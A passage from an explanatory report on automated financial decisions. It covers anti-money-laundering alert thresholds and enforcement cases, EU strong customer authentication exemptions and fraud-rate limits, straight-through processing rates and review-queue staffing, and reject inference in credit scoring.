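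Bank of America's yields of 38% to 45% were far above any level that this argument could justify. They apply only to groups near the threshold, but those are the groups that a small change to the threshold would have sent to investigators, so their yield should decide whether to make the change. Groups with two or three points were presumably much safer to ignore.

Automatic closure can fail in smaller banks too. In May 2026, the OCC (2026) announced an order against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York. According to Willkie (2026), a law firm, the bank's automated triage system had “auto-closed a very high percentage” of its alerts, including some that staff should have examined further. When a system closes a high percentage of alerts, even a small error rate among those closed can add up to many missed cases. But a high percentage doesn't prove a fault by itself, since a badly designed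 rule can produce thousands of harmless alerts.

A bank has a limited number of analysts on any given day, so it makes sense for them to start with the highest-scoring alerts. Over several years, though, the bank can hire more analysts. If it sets the score threshold to match last year's headcount, it lets its budget determine which customers it treats as suspicious.

Regulators had penalised another bank for the same practice long before the Bank of America case. Manatt's *BSA AML Failures Prove Costly* describes a Minneapolis-based bank that agreed to pay $613 million for failures between 2009 and 2014. It had capped the number of alerts to suit its staffing and concealed the cap from the OCC. When the bank tested transactions it would otherwise have ignored, it found that it should have filed SARs on more than 25% of them, and in some tests on as many as 80%.

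Penalties make missed cases costly for the bank. Dividing FinCEN's $1.2 billion penalty by the 8,900 missed SARs gives about $135,000 each, although the penalty also covered other violations. A bank that expected to pay that much for every miss, and $390 for an investigation, would investigate any alert with more than about a 0.3% chance of being reportable. Its investigators would spend almost all their time on harmless customers. Regulators discover only some misses, so the expected cost is lower and harder for a bank to estimate. This is a good reason for a bank to set a limit on missed cases in advance and have it approved by someone outside the department that pays the analysts.

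Crowley and Priamursky argue that if a system with readable rules could fail for nearly seven years, AI tools whose reasoning is harder to check carry greater risks. They say it is unclear whether Bank of America used AI, but its automated systems followed fixed rules. The comparison is less worrying for machine learning than it sounds, because the bank's staff could read the rules and had tests showing that the points were wrong. A lack of transparency therefore does not explain why the threshold stayed at 20. A model trained on the results of those tests might well have given the high-risk factors more weight. But managers would still have had to choose the score at which it opened a case, and a better model would not have given them the 750 extra people they expected to need.

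## Exempting low-risk payments from extra authentication

A bank that doubts an online payment can ask the customer to confirm it, which takes seconds, whereas an analyst might not open an alert for days. EU law makes this check the default for electronic payments and lets banks skip it when their software finds a payment low-risk. A referral in this design therefore goes to the customer, who has to prove who she is. (The section on staffing the review queue covers analysts who review alerts on instant payments.)

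The check, legally called strong customer authentication, requires the customer to give at least two of three kinds of proof: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint. The requirement comes from the EU's second Payment Services Directive, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) contains the detailed rules. For remote payments, such as those made over the internet, the authentication code works for only one amount and one payee, so a thief who steals it can't use it to send the money elsewhere.

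### When a provider can skip the check

The regulation exempts several kinds of payment by fixed rule, including small contactless purchases and payments to someone the customer has listed as trusted. Another exemption, for transaction risk analysis, requires the provider (the bank or other firm handling the payment) to assess each remote payment. The provider's software has to check the payment in real time, and a single warning sign, such as unusual spending or malware, rules out the exemption. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which maintains the British version of the rules, says the provider should “revert to strong customer authentication” if the payment doesn't qualify as low-risk (FCA, 2025).

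For example, a customer who orders a €180 pair of shoes on her usual phone might not notice any check. If the same order came from an unfamiliar device in another country, she would have to approve it with her fingerprint. Most customers manage this easily, but some can't find their phone or give up, and the shop loses the sale.

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, states that a provider that skips authentication becomes liable if the payment is unauthorised. The cost formula for the referral band can show when skipping the check is still worthwhile. For example, using invented figures, a €200 purchase might need a check that costs €0.05, stops 90% of fraudsters and makes 5% of genuine customers give up. A provider that earns €0.40 on the payment should skip the check only if the chance of fraud is below about 0.04%. A shop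 that earned €40 on the sale and bore the fraud loss itself would skip it up to about 1.1%. Shops therefore have reason to want many more exemptions than providers do, and a provider competing for their business may feel pressure to grant them.

### The fraud-rate limits

The regulation limits the size of the payments a provider may exempt, based on the provider's fraud rate. The table gives the rates in a June 2017 draft of the regulation's annex, which EBA (2017) published. A provider should check them against the annex in force where it operates.

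| Largest payment the provider may exempt | Maximum fraud rate for remote card payments | Maximum fraud rate for remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Credit transfers, which move money directly from one account to another, have stricter fraud-rate limits than card payments, but these are easier for providers to meet. The EBA and ECB put the 2024 fraud rate at 0.001% for remote credit transfers and 0.091% for remote card payments. A provider with average fraud rates could therefore exempt credit transfers up to €500 but card payments only up to €100. But providers rarely use the exemption for credit transfers, perhaps out of caution.

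Article 19, in the regulation's chapter *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, defines the fraud rate as

value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments / value of all remote payments of the same type

over a rolling 90 days. Money that the provider later recovers still counts as fraud. Because the rate uses value, one fraudulent payment of €400 counts as much as four of €100.

Suppose a provider handles €50 million of remote card payments in a quarter, of which €25,000 is fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, which is within the 0.06% allowed for exempting payments up to €250. If fraud rises to €35,000, the rate is 0.07%. Under Article 20, the provider must report this to its supervisor immediately, but it can keep the €250 limit for now. If the rate is still above 0.06% in the next quarter, the provider must stop exempting payments over €100. It can resume only after its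 rate has been at or below 0.06% for a quarter.

The grace period applies only to providers that have already qualified. Under EBA guidance, providers needed a low enough fraud rate on the day the rules took effect, 14 September 2019, with no transitional arrangements.

### How a good average hides a bad segment

The fraud rate covers authenticated and exempted payments together, as the EBA confirmed in answer to a question about the limits. A provider can therefore meet its limit even if fraud is common in one part of its business.

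Suppose the €50 million consists of €45 million spent on groceries, with €9,000 of fraud, and €5 million spent on gift cards, with €16,000 of fraud. The overall fraud rate is 0.05%, so the provider may exempt payments up to €250 in both segments. But the rate for gift cards is 0.32%, more than twice the highest rate at which a provider handling only gift cards could exempt any payments. If grocery spending then grows by €10 million at the same fraud rate, gift-card fraud can reach €25,000, or 0.5% of gift-card spending, before the provider's overall rate exceeds its limit.

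Screening each payment should keep most of the risky gift-card purchases out of the exemption, but if it works badly for gift cards, the overall fraud rate may not show it. The records required by law don't show it either. Article 21 of the European Commission's regulation requires providers to record the value of fraud at least quarterly for each type of payment, with remote payments separate from others. To detect the problem, a provider also needs to break down fraud by kind of shop and customer, and to calculate a separate fraud rate for the payments it exempts.

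Using an average can also penalise good customers. If gift-card fraud rises to €26,000 and pushes the overall rate to 0.07%, grocery shoppers could lose their exemptions above €100, although fraud in their segment is still 0.02%. The provider could restore the higher limit by dropping the gift-card sellers, but the fraudsters might follow them to another provider.

A card payment also involves two providers, the bank that issued the card and the acquirer, which handles the payment for the shop. A question in EBA's *Criteria for the application of the transaction risk analysis (TRA) exemption* is based on the view that each can use the exemption on the strength of its own fraud rate, whatever the other's rate is. On that view, a risky shop could get more exemptions by moving to an acquirer whose other shops have little fraud. (The section on people who learn the approval limits covers deliberate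 probing by fraudsters.)

### Fraud on exempted and authenticated payments

Risk analysis was the most common reason for skipping authentication on remote card payments in 2024, accounting for about 29% of the unauthenticated ones by number. The EBA and ECB give these fraud rates, by value, for the second half of the year:

| Reason for skipping authentication on a remote card payment | Fraud rate |
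|---|---|
| Secure corporate payment system | 0.02% |
| Payee trusted by the customer | 0.02% |
| Risk analysis | 0.08% |
| Low value | 0.11% |
| Payment started by the merchant under an earlier agreement | 0.12% |
| Recurring payment | 0.13% |
| Other, including payments reported as outside the rules | 0.16% |

The €250 limit of 0.06% applies to all of a provider's remote card payments, not only the exempted ones, so the 0.08% rate for risk analysis doesn't mean that providers broke it. The rate for all remote card payments was only slightly higher, at 0.091%, which suggests that the software is far from perfect at finding safe payments. For e-money, such as prepaid balances, remote payments exempted by risk analysis had a fraud rate of 0.142%, nearly eight times the rate for e-money as a whole.

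The EBA and ECB doubt some of the classifications. Providers reported 26% of unauthenticated remote card payments as outside the scope of the rules, a share the two institutions consider high enough to investigate. If some of these payments needed an exemption, the figures for the other categories may be incomplete.

These rates don't show how much fraud authentication would have prevented. Providers exempt payments that look safe, so if their screening works, exempted payments would have had less fraud than others even under identical checks. This effect makes authentication look harmful in credit transfers, where authenticated payments have a higher fraud rate than exempted ones. The EBA and ECB explain that providers tend to authenticate larger or riskier transfers, while exempted ones include transfers between a customer's own accounts, which are less likely to attract fraud.

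Among card payments within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the fraud rate was twice as high without authentication as with it. This is consistent with authentication working, but the comparison mixes online purchases with contactless payments in shops, where fraud is rare. When the recipient was outside the area, where authentication is often not mandatory, the fraud rate was 17 times the domestic rate. This gap does not measure the effect of authentication either, because sellers outside the area may differ in many other ways.

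In its press release on the report, EBA (2025) says the data confirm that the requirement has helped reduce fraud. That is plausible, but the data begin in 2022, two years after the EBA says the requirement took effect, so they include no period before it for comparison.

A provider could measure the effect of authentication by requiring it for a random half of the payments it would normally exempt, as in the test suggested for underwriters. If fraud affects eight in 10,000 exempted payments and authentication halves that, about 60,000 payments in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The test would also show how many genuine customers give up when asked to authenticate. The provider can't learn this from failed checks alone because it doesn't know which of them involved fraudsters.

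### Scams that pass authentication

Authentication shows that the right customer approved a payment, but not that she knew whom she was paying. A fraudster can phone her, claim to be from her bank and persuade her to move her savings to a "safe account". The fraudster doesn't need her password, because she will pass the check herself.

In 2024, such manipulation accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers, or nearly €1.9 billion of the €2.5 billion total, up from 65% a year earlier. It accounted for only about 9% of the value of remote card fraud. In a webinar summarised in The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026), the payments consultant Karl Illing said that fraud has moved “around authentication rather than through it”.

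Authentication catches almost none of these cases (s is close to zero in the cost formula), so asking for it more often would inconvenience customers without preventing many scams. A provider would do better to look for signs of the scam itself, such as a first payment to a new account that many other customers have also just started paying. It could then delay the payment or call the customer.

But the provider may have little financial reason to do this. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38% for cards. The EBA and ECB suggest this may be partly because some countries treat every authenticated payment as authorised by the customer. If the customer bears the whole loss, L in the formula is zero for the provider, so under the formula it has no reason to check the payment.

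### EU and UK rules in late 2026

A new EU Payment Services Regulation would change part of this incentive. According to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), consumers would be entitled to a refund if a fraudster impersonated their payment provider through its own communication channels and tricked them into paying. They would have to report the fraud promptly to the provider and the police, and would lose the refund if the provider proved that they had acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Victims of some other scams, such as customers who pay a fake builder, would have no claim under this rule.

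The regulation would also require both the payer's and the payee's provider to monitor payments in real time, according to The Paypers. The payee's provider may see something that the payer's provider can't, such as an account that receives money from many strangers and empties within minutes.

The risk-analysis exemption would remain. Zammit and Savona, of the law firm WH Partners, write that the agreed text makes it clearer how the exemption applies. Sartor and Orban (2026) write in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026* that the EBA must write new technical standards, including on the exemption criteria, within 12 months of the regulation entering into force, so the fraud-rate limits could still change.

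The regulation was not yet law in mid-November 2026. The Council, which represents EU governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*), but Legal 500 wrote on 19 November that the European Parliament had yet to adopt the text. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's news agency report *Ue*, the measures will apply in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication, which means between June and September 2028 if publication takes place in December 2026. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* gives a longer period, 27 months from entry into force, for the rules on checking the payee's name. Until the new rules apply, providers in the EU have to follow the existing ones.

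The UK government has confirmed that it will revoke the authentication requirements in its payment regulations so that the FCA can write rules focused more on outcomes, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026). The *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator* says the FCA will be able to keep aspects of the requirements in its own rules and guidance. UK firms can already delay a suspected fraudulent payment by up to 72 hours, which gives them time to talk to a customer whom a fraudster is manipulating.

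A wider government consultation on UK payment law closed on 6 October 2026. Mondaq's *To Modernity And Beyond!* (2026) reports that the government hoped to respond by the end of the year and appears to want the new regime in force by the end of 2028, but that both dates could slip. If the FCA drops the fixed fraud-rate limits, each UK provider will have to decide for itself what fraud rate is low enough to skip authentication.

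## Measuring the straight-through rate and staffing the review queue

The straight-through rate has no standard formula, unlike a payment provider's fraud rate, which EU law says how to calculate. One operation can therefore report very different straight-through rates depending on which formula it uses. The choice matters for staffing because someone has to spend time on every case that the software does not finish.

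### Six rates from the same claims

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims in a month. The figures here and for the lender later in the section are invented. All but 10 customers report their loss in the app without help from staff. Rules on injuries and large amounts send 500 claims to adjusters, which leaves 500 eligible for an automatic decision. Software pays 360 of these, denies 40 because the policy had lapsed and refers the other 100. Adjusters later change 60 of the 400 automatic decisions, mostly because a garage finds more damage. The automatic payments average $800, and the 540 claims that adjusters pay average $6,000.

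| What the insurer counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reported without help from staff | 990 / 1,000 | 99% |
| Automatic decisions, out of eligible claims | 400 / 500 | 80% |
| Automatic decisions, out of all claims | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
| Automatic payments, out of all claims | 360 / 1,000 | 36% |
| Automatic decisions that nobody later changed, out of all claims | 340 / 1,000 | 34% |
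| Money paid automatically, out of all money paid | $288,000 / $3,528,000 | 8% |

The most natural headline figure is 40%, the share of claims the software decided. A manager planning how many adjusters to hire needs the 34%, because adjusters also spent time on the 60 corrected claims. The last figure is so low because the software handled only small claims.

The 99% figure covers only intake, the first step. Assured, which sells claims software, defines straight-through processing as running from the first notice of loss to final settlement without manual work. Intake is also the step insurers have automated most. Adacta's *State of Claims Process Automation 2026* surveyed 110 senior insurance decision-makers in Europe and found that 58% named intake as an automated step. Only 17% named setting reserves, the money an insurer puts aside for what a claim may eventually cost.

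The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together US state insurance regulators, drafted separate categories for digital, hybrid and traditional claims. In NAIC's *Market Conduct Annual Statement Blanks (D) Working Group* (2021), the chair confirmed that a claim that starts as digital and later involves a person counts as hybrid. Members still found the draft unclear on how to classify a claim when an adjuster looks at photographs on a screen without inspecting the car. An insurer that called such claims digital could report a high straight-through rate even though adjusters worked on every one of them.

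### Published rates

Insurers fully automated only 7% of claims in personal lines, such as home and car insurance, according to Contentree's 2023 summary of an industry report. For that report, *Straight-Through Processing in Underwriting and Claims* (2023), Datos Insights surveyed and spoke with the chief information officers of 57 insurers in early 2023. Many insurers did not track their rates systematically, so some answers were probably estimates. The figure is more than three years old and is best treated as historical.

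Adacta's newer survey, from late 2025, found that 51% of respondents automated 10% or less of their claims decisions, and that only 8% automated more than half. Adacta sells insurance software, so it benefits if insurers believe they have a lot left to automate. The survey also can't show whether the 7% has risen, because its figures are shares of respondents, not of claims. If one insurer with a million claims automated 60% of them and nine insurers with 10,000 claims each automated 5%, nine out of ten insurers would be in the lowest group, but software would have decided 55% of all claims. A claim can also involve several decisions, for example on coverage, fraud and payment. An insurer that automated one of four decisions on every claim could report 25% with no straight-through claims.

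Datos Insights (2026), summarising a conference it held in April 2025, reports that 21% of insurers use AI in claims processing. Like the 70% figure for US car insurers mentioned earlier, this counts any use of AI, so it is not a straight-through rate.

Regulators' data could eventually give a better answer. NAIC (2024) told insurers that questions on digital claim handling were new for the 2023 data year. In the current form, *Private Passenger Auto Data Call & Definitions* (2026), NAIC asks car insurers to break down collision, comprehensive and property-damage claims by how digitally they handled them. A total from these returns would count claims instead of opinions, but it would still depend on insurers classifying hybrid claims consistently.

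### When the rate becomes a target

A manager who has to raise the straight-through rate can improve the software, but loosening a threshold is quicker. With the costs used earlier to set the referral band, a lender should refer an applicant with a 5% chance of default. Automatic approval would raise the rate but cost the lender an average of $42 more than sending her application to review. The loss will not be visible for months, and the manager may meet the target before then.

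A manager can also raise the rate without automating any more cases, by changing which ones count as eligible. If the insurer above reclassified 60 of its 100 referred claims as too complex for automation, its rate among eligible claims would rise from 80% to 91% (400 of 440), but adjusters would have the same work as before.

Some targets leave out denials. Decerto's *AI Claims Decisioning Framework 2026* describes a US insurer whose head of claims wanted a straight-through rate of 30–40% on the “approve path” within 18 to 24 months. A target like this gives managers no reason to deny more claims automatically, but it still rewards them for paying claims that an adjuster should have seen.

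Even a genuine increase in the straight-through rate changes the reviewers' work. Datos Insights' article on its 2023 report presents this as a benefit because experienced staff can concentrate on complex cases, but those cases take longer. Suppose ten reviewers receive 200 cases a day, of which 100 take 10 minutes each and 100 take 38 minutes each. If software decides 50 of the quick cases, referrals fall by 25%, but the work falls by only about 10%. A manager who cut the team by a quarter would create a backlog. The remaining reviewers would also seem slower, since each would finish about 17 cases a day instead of 20.

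### What to report alongside the rate

The most useful figure to report alongside the straight-through rate is the share of automatic decisions that were wrong, because that share is likely to rise when a manager loosens a threshold. Measuring it requires people to check a random sample of those decisions (see the section on estimating the errors among cases no one reviewed). Reopened cases and complaints are easier to count, but they include only the mistakes that someone notices, and an insurance payment that is too low may go unnoticed.

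The override rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the software's recommendation. It is hard to interpret alone, because a rise may mean that the software has got worse or that reviewers now receive harder cases, while a fall may mean that the software has improved or that tired reviewers have stopped questioning it. A sudden change is a good reason to read some of the files.

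Firms should report speed separately for automatic and reviewed cases. If an insurer pays 510 of 1,000 claims on the day they arrive, its median payment time is zero days, even if the other 490 take three months. The NAIC working group planned to collect median payment times for each category of claim as well as for all claims. Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, told the regulators that a separate breakdown would keep digital claims from skewing the other figures.

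### How a queue grows

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a day and software decides 80% of them. The other 200 go to 11 underwriters, who can each review 20 a day, or 220 in total. If the straight-through rate falls to 75%, 250 applications need a review, a quarter more than before, and the backlog grows by 30 a day. After 20 working days, 600 applications are waiting, which is 2.7 days' work for the whole team.

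Even if the rate returns to 80%, the team can clear only 20 old applications a day on top of the new ones, so it needs another 30 working days to catch up.

Waits lengthen even before the team reaches capacity, because applications don't arrive evenly. Suppose a team can review 220 applications a day. If 160 need a review on Monday and 240 on Tuesday, the average is 200, but 20 are still waiting on Tuesday evening. The underwriters had spare time on Monday but couldn't use it on applications that hadn't arrived. The less spare time a team has, the longer it takes to clear the backlog, and the more likely another busy day will come first.

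The table applies Erlang C, a standard formula from queueing theory, to the 11 underwriters. It assumes that applications arrive at random, that all underwriters draw on a single queue, and that reviews take 24 minutes on average but vary widely.

| Straight-through rate | Referrals a day | Share of underwriters' time in use | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 180 | 82% | 5 minutes |
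| 80% | 200 | 91% | 16 minutes |
| 79% | 210 | 95% | 40 minutes |
| 78.5% | 215 | 98% | 88 minutes |

A fall in the straight-through rate from 80% to 78.5% makes the average wait for review more than five times as long, even though the team can still handle every application. Real waits would be longer if many applications arrived at the same time of day. A lender that staffs its queue for an average day therefore has almost no protection against a small change in the software's behaviour.

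### Block's backlog

A shortage of reviewers can last for years at a fast-growing firm. Block, the US company that owns the payment service Cash App, had about 18,000 money-laundering alerts waiting in 2018 and more than 169,000 by 2020, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* of April 2025. The department says the backlog grew partly because Block failed to predict how many alerts its new customers would generate, and partly because new monitoring tools raised more alerts. A bank that improves its monitoring needs more analysts from the day it turns on the new tools.

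The daily shortfall was probably modest. If the backlog grew by 151,000 alerts over two years, Block fell behind by about 300 each working day. Assuming each analyst could clear 20 alerts a day, 15 more analysts would have stopped the backlog from growing.

Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days from an alert to review it and recommend whether to file a SAR. The department examined reports from February 2021 to September 2022 and found that investigations began an average of 70 days after the alert. Block filed the reports after an average of 129 days, and some took more than a year. The department said suspicious activity could continue on Block's platforms in the meantime.

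Averages like these can mislead anyone managing a backlog. An alert enters the average filing time only once the firm has filed a report on it, so the average can look good while old alerts pile up, then rise when the firm files reports on them. A firm should also track the age of the cases still waiting, especially the oldest.

Block agreed to pay $40 million and hire an independent monitor for at least a year. The company said it did not admit the findings, according to Claims Journal (2025). The department credited Block with spending heavily to clear the backlog and hiring more compliance staff. CSBS's *State Regulators Issue $80 Million Penalty to Block, Inc., Cash App* reports that 48 state regulators fined Block $80 million in a separate case.

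### Reviews with a deadline of minutes

An instant payment can't wait 70 days for an analyst. Brazil's central bank runs Pix, which handled about 5.9 billion instant transfers a month in 2025. Nobody can reverse a transfer once it has settled, and thieves often move the money on within minutes. The central bank's recovery process returned only about 9% of the money involved in fraud complaints that banks accepted that year. A bank that suspects fraud can hold a payment for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If no analyst has decided by then, the payment goes through.

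In *PixSim*, Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) simulated this system to see what happens when analysts are scarce. They compared two main ways of choosing payments for review. A fixed rule blocked the payments with the highest fraud scores and sent the next highest to analysts, however many payments were already waiting. A queue-aware rule required a higher score for review as the queue grew, and only analysts could block payments. The table shows averages over ten simulated runs. Without any checks, victims lost 78% of the money at stake.

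| Analysts | Reviews that expired, fixed rule | Reviews that expired, queue-aware rule | Money lost, fixed rule | Money lost, queue-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 1% | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 1% | 18% | 22% |
| 4 | 59% | 3% | 29% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 12% | 34% | 32% |

The fixed rule produced enough alerts to keep about five analysts busy. Six could keep up, but five had no spare capacity, and almost a fifth of the reviews expired. When a team is overloaded, the fixed rule lets payments through because of their place in the queue, even if their scores are high. The queue-aware rule drops the lowest-scoring reviews first, which is usually better when there are too few analysts.

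With six analysts, the fixed rule still lost less money because it stopped the most suspicious payments without using any of the analysts' time. Halving the team removed that advantage. The row for four analysts suggests that the queue-aware rule is better at that size, but when Zeimarani and colleagues ran ten more simulations, the difference was too small to confirm this, so the results don't show at what team size a bank should switch rules.

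Scheduling mattered as much as the number of analysts. When six analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of reviews under the fixed rule expired and victims lost 27% of the money. Matching the same hours to the daily pattern of payments reduced those figures to 2% and 12%. A bank with a long queue should check whether its shifts match the times when cases arrive before it hires more analysts.

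When a review expires, nobody has looked at the payment, so it also counts as a straight-through decision. A bank that halved its review team under the fixed rule would report a higher straight-through rate, and the increase would consist entirely of payments it had held as suspicious.

Zeimarani and colleagues warn that all their results on team size depend on assumptions about the analysts. They had no public data on how long reviews take or how often analysts are right, so they assumed a median review time of six minutes. They also assumed that analysts stop 85% of payments by thieves who have taken over an account, but only 55% of those in which a fraudster has persuaded the customer to pay. The simulation came close to the real recovery rate for 2025, but that comparison did not test the assumptions about analysts. The simulated analysts also stay equally accurate as the queue grows,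 whereas real ones might rush and make more mistakes. The code is public, so a bank could replace these assumptions with timings and error rates from its own staff.

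## Estimating the errors among cases no one reviewed

A firm can measure how long its analysts take and how many cases are waiting, but its records don't contain the outcomes of cases that its software settled and no one reviewed. This selective-labels problem affects refused loans, closed alerts and quickly paid claims.

These gaps matter more than random ones would, because the decision that hides the outcome depends on how risky the case looked, and sometimes on things nobody recorded. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge released him, and the judge may have acted on something missing from the data. The same problem arises when an underwriter refuses an applicant because of an evasive phone call that nobody recorded.

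### What the data show without assumptions

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and accepts 700, and 35 of those borrowers default, a rate of 5%. (The loan, alert and claim examples in this section are invented unless they name a source.) If all 300 refused applicants would have repaid, the default rate for all 1,000 would have been 3.5%. If all 300 would have defaulted, it would have been 33.5%. The lender's data are compatible with any rate in between.

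Collecting more applications doesn't narrow the range if the lender refuses the same share of them, because that share is the width of the range. For a selective lender, the range can be almost useless. *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives figures for LendingClub, a US online lender that published data on the applications it turned down. In 2012 it received 390,644 applications and made 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted. The default rate on the loans was 16%, but the rate for all applicants could have been anywhere from 2% to 89%.

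Modest assumptions narrow the range a lot. If the 300 refused applicants were at least as risky as the accepted ones, the bottom of the range rises from 3.5% to 5%. If they were also no more than three times as risky, the top falls from 33.5% to 8%. A manager can question the figure of three more easily than an assumption hidden in a statistical method.

Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, applied the same idea to a German bank's scorecard, the model that turns an applicant's characteristics into a score. Among existing customers, nine coefficients were statistically significant when he used only accepted applicants. He then allowed for the bank being up to 1.65 times as likely to accept a good applicant as a bad one with an identical record. Only the coefficient for the lowest credit-bureau class still clearly pointed in the same direction. Fairly small amounts of unrecorded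 judgement can therefore leave the direction of most of a scorecard's estimated effects uncertain.

### Methods that fill in the missing outcomes

Reject inference replaces the range with a single estimate. Each method relies on a different assumption, which the lender usually can't check with the data it has.

Reweighting uses accepted borrowers to represent similar applicants who were refused. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) describes the steps. The lender estimates how likely it was to accept each application, sorts the applications into bands by that likelihood, and gives more weight to borrowers in bands where it refused a larger share of applicants. In a band with 100 accepted and 300 refused applicants, each borrower counts four times. If 10 of the 100 defaulted, the method assumes that 30 of the 300 would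 have too.

This is right only if the lender's choices within a band were unrelated to who would repay. The assumption fails when a skilled underwriter makes those choices, because the better she is at spotting bad applicants, the more the people she refuses differ from the accepted borrowers used to represent them. It can also fail without any human judgement, for example if the old scorecard used a characteristic that the new one leaves out.

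Reweighting also requires that some borrowers of every kind were accepted. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls this condition rarely reasonable, because some cases are so easy to refuse that everyone refuses them. According to Bücker, the lowest credit score on any loan that LendingClub funded in 2014 was 662, and 66% of the applications it declined had scores below that, so no funded borrower could represent them. At the German bank, which accepted only 6.5% of new customers, one accepted applicant had to count as 307 people. After reweighting, the bank's 4,000 accepted applications carried about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones.

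A lender can also train a model on its borrowers, use its scores to label each refused applicant as good or bad, and then train a new model on all applicants. This assumes that the pattern among accepted borrowers continues beyond the threshold. The labels contain no new facts about refused applicants, so if the first model is wrong about self-employed people, the second will learn the same mistake from more examples.

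A variant called parcelling assumes that refused applicants are riskier than borrowers with the same score. If 10% of borrowers in a score band defaulted, the lender might label 15% of the refused applicants in that band as bad. This can account for an underwriter's skill in refusing the riskier applicants, but only if the lender guesses the extra five percentage points correctly.

Lenders can sometimes replace the guess with a real outcome, because an applicant they refuse may borrow elsewhere. Crook and Banasik cite a study of business leases by Ash and Meester, who used credit-bureau records of how refused applicants had repaid other lenders. The resulting estimates of the share of bad cases were considerably closer to the truth than estimates from accepted applicants alone. But the records cover only applicants whom another lender accepted, perhaps for a smaller loan or at a higher rate.

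Selection models, which the economist James Heckman introduced in 1979, estimate acceptance and repayment together. Suppose that applicants whom underwriters accepted despite weak files repaid more often than their files predicted. The underwriters had probably noticed something good about them, which suggests that refused applicants with similar files were less likely to repay. The model measures this link between acceptance and repayment and uses it to estimate how the refused applicants would have done. It assumes that the unexplained parts of both outcomes follow a normal distribution. It works much better if something affected acceptance but not repayment, such as a temporary shortage of funds that made the lender refuse more people than usual.

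Bücker examined a related method, which needs a characteristic that predicts repayment but played no part in acceptance. In 2013, he and two colleagues had used the number of months an applicant had spent at their current address. This had almost no influence on the bank's decisions, but Bücker now finds that it hardly predicted default either. The 2013 estimate implied that the odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for an applicant who would repay as for one with the same characteristics who would default. His new range for that figure is 1.6 to about 630,000.

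None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics would have worked, and neither would any of the six Bücker tested at LendingClub. His explanation is that a scorecard built to predict default will use whatever predicts default. The exceptions are characteristics that affect risk in a way the scorecard can't represent. For example, if very short and very long working hours both signal risk, a scorecard that only adds or subtracts points per hour will miss the pattern. But a lender would need to know about such a pattern before it could look for it.

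A lender can estimate how some refused applicants would have repaid by comparing underwriters who differ in strictness. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) credits this approach to Lakkaraju and colleagues, who in 2017 used overlap between decision-makers to put bounds on the outcomes of refused cases. Suppose a lender assigns applications to underwriters at random. A lenient underwriter approves 90 out of 100 and nine of those borrowers default, while a strict one approves 70 out of 100 and three default. If the lenient underwriter would approve everyone the strict one would, the extra 20 borrowers account for six defaults, a rate of 30%. The comparison gives no information about the 10 applicants whom even the lenient underwriter refuses.

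The comparison fails if the strict underwriter receives harder applications. It also doesn't work for straight-through refusals, because the software applies one threshold to everyone, which leaves no difference in strictness to compare. A lender that has moved its threshold can compare borrowers from before and after the move, although the economy may also have changed.

### Whether reject inference improves lending

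Hand and Henley wrote an early review, *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993). They criticize reweighting because it gives biased estimates when the old scorecard used information that the new one lacks, as Crook and Banasik explain.

Crook and Banasik could test the method because they had data from a lender that had temporarily given credit to almost everyone who applied. The lender recorded which of about 12,000 applicants in 1997 it would normally have refused (roughly a third) and whether each of the 12,000 repaid. A model trained only on the applicants the lender would normally have accepted ranked all applicants almost as well as a model trained on everyone, with an area under the curve of 0.782 against 0.784. Reject inference therefore had almost no room to improve the ranking, and reweighting made it slightly worse (0.777).

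Missing outcomes distorted the lender's estimate of its own accuracy much more. The accepted-only model appeared to classify 76% of cases correctly when tested on accepted applicants, but the figure for all applicants was 71%.

*Reject inference in survival analysis by augmentation* (2010) said that earlier studies had found “no appreciable benefit” from reweighting in the standard scoring models. But lenders that refuse most applicants have more to learn about the people they refuse, and newer models use far more data. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues tested ten approaches on small loans made in Spain by the online lender Monedo, where several of the researchers had worked. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, so the researchers could test each model on people the lender would normally have refused. The table shows some of the results. The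 last column is the share of bad loans if the lender used the model to accept the safest 20–40% of applicants.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | Area under the curve | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by score with a fixed cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman-type model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
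| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

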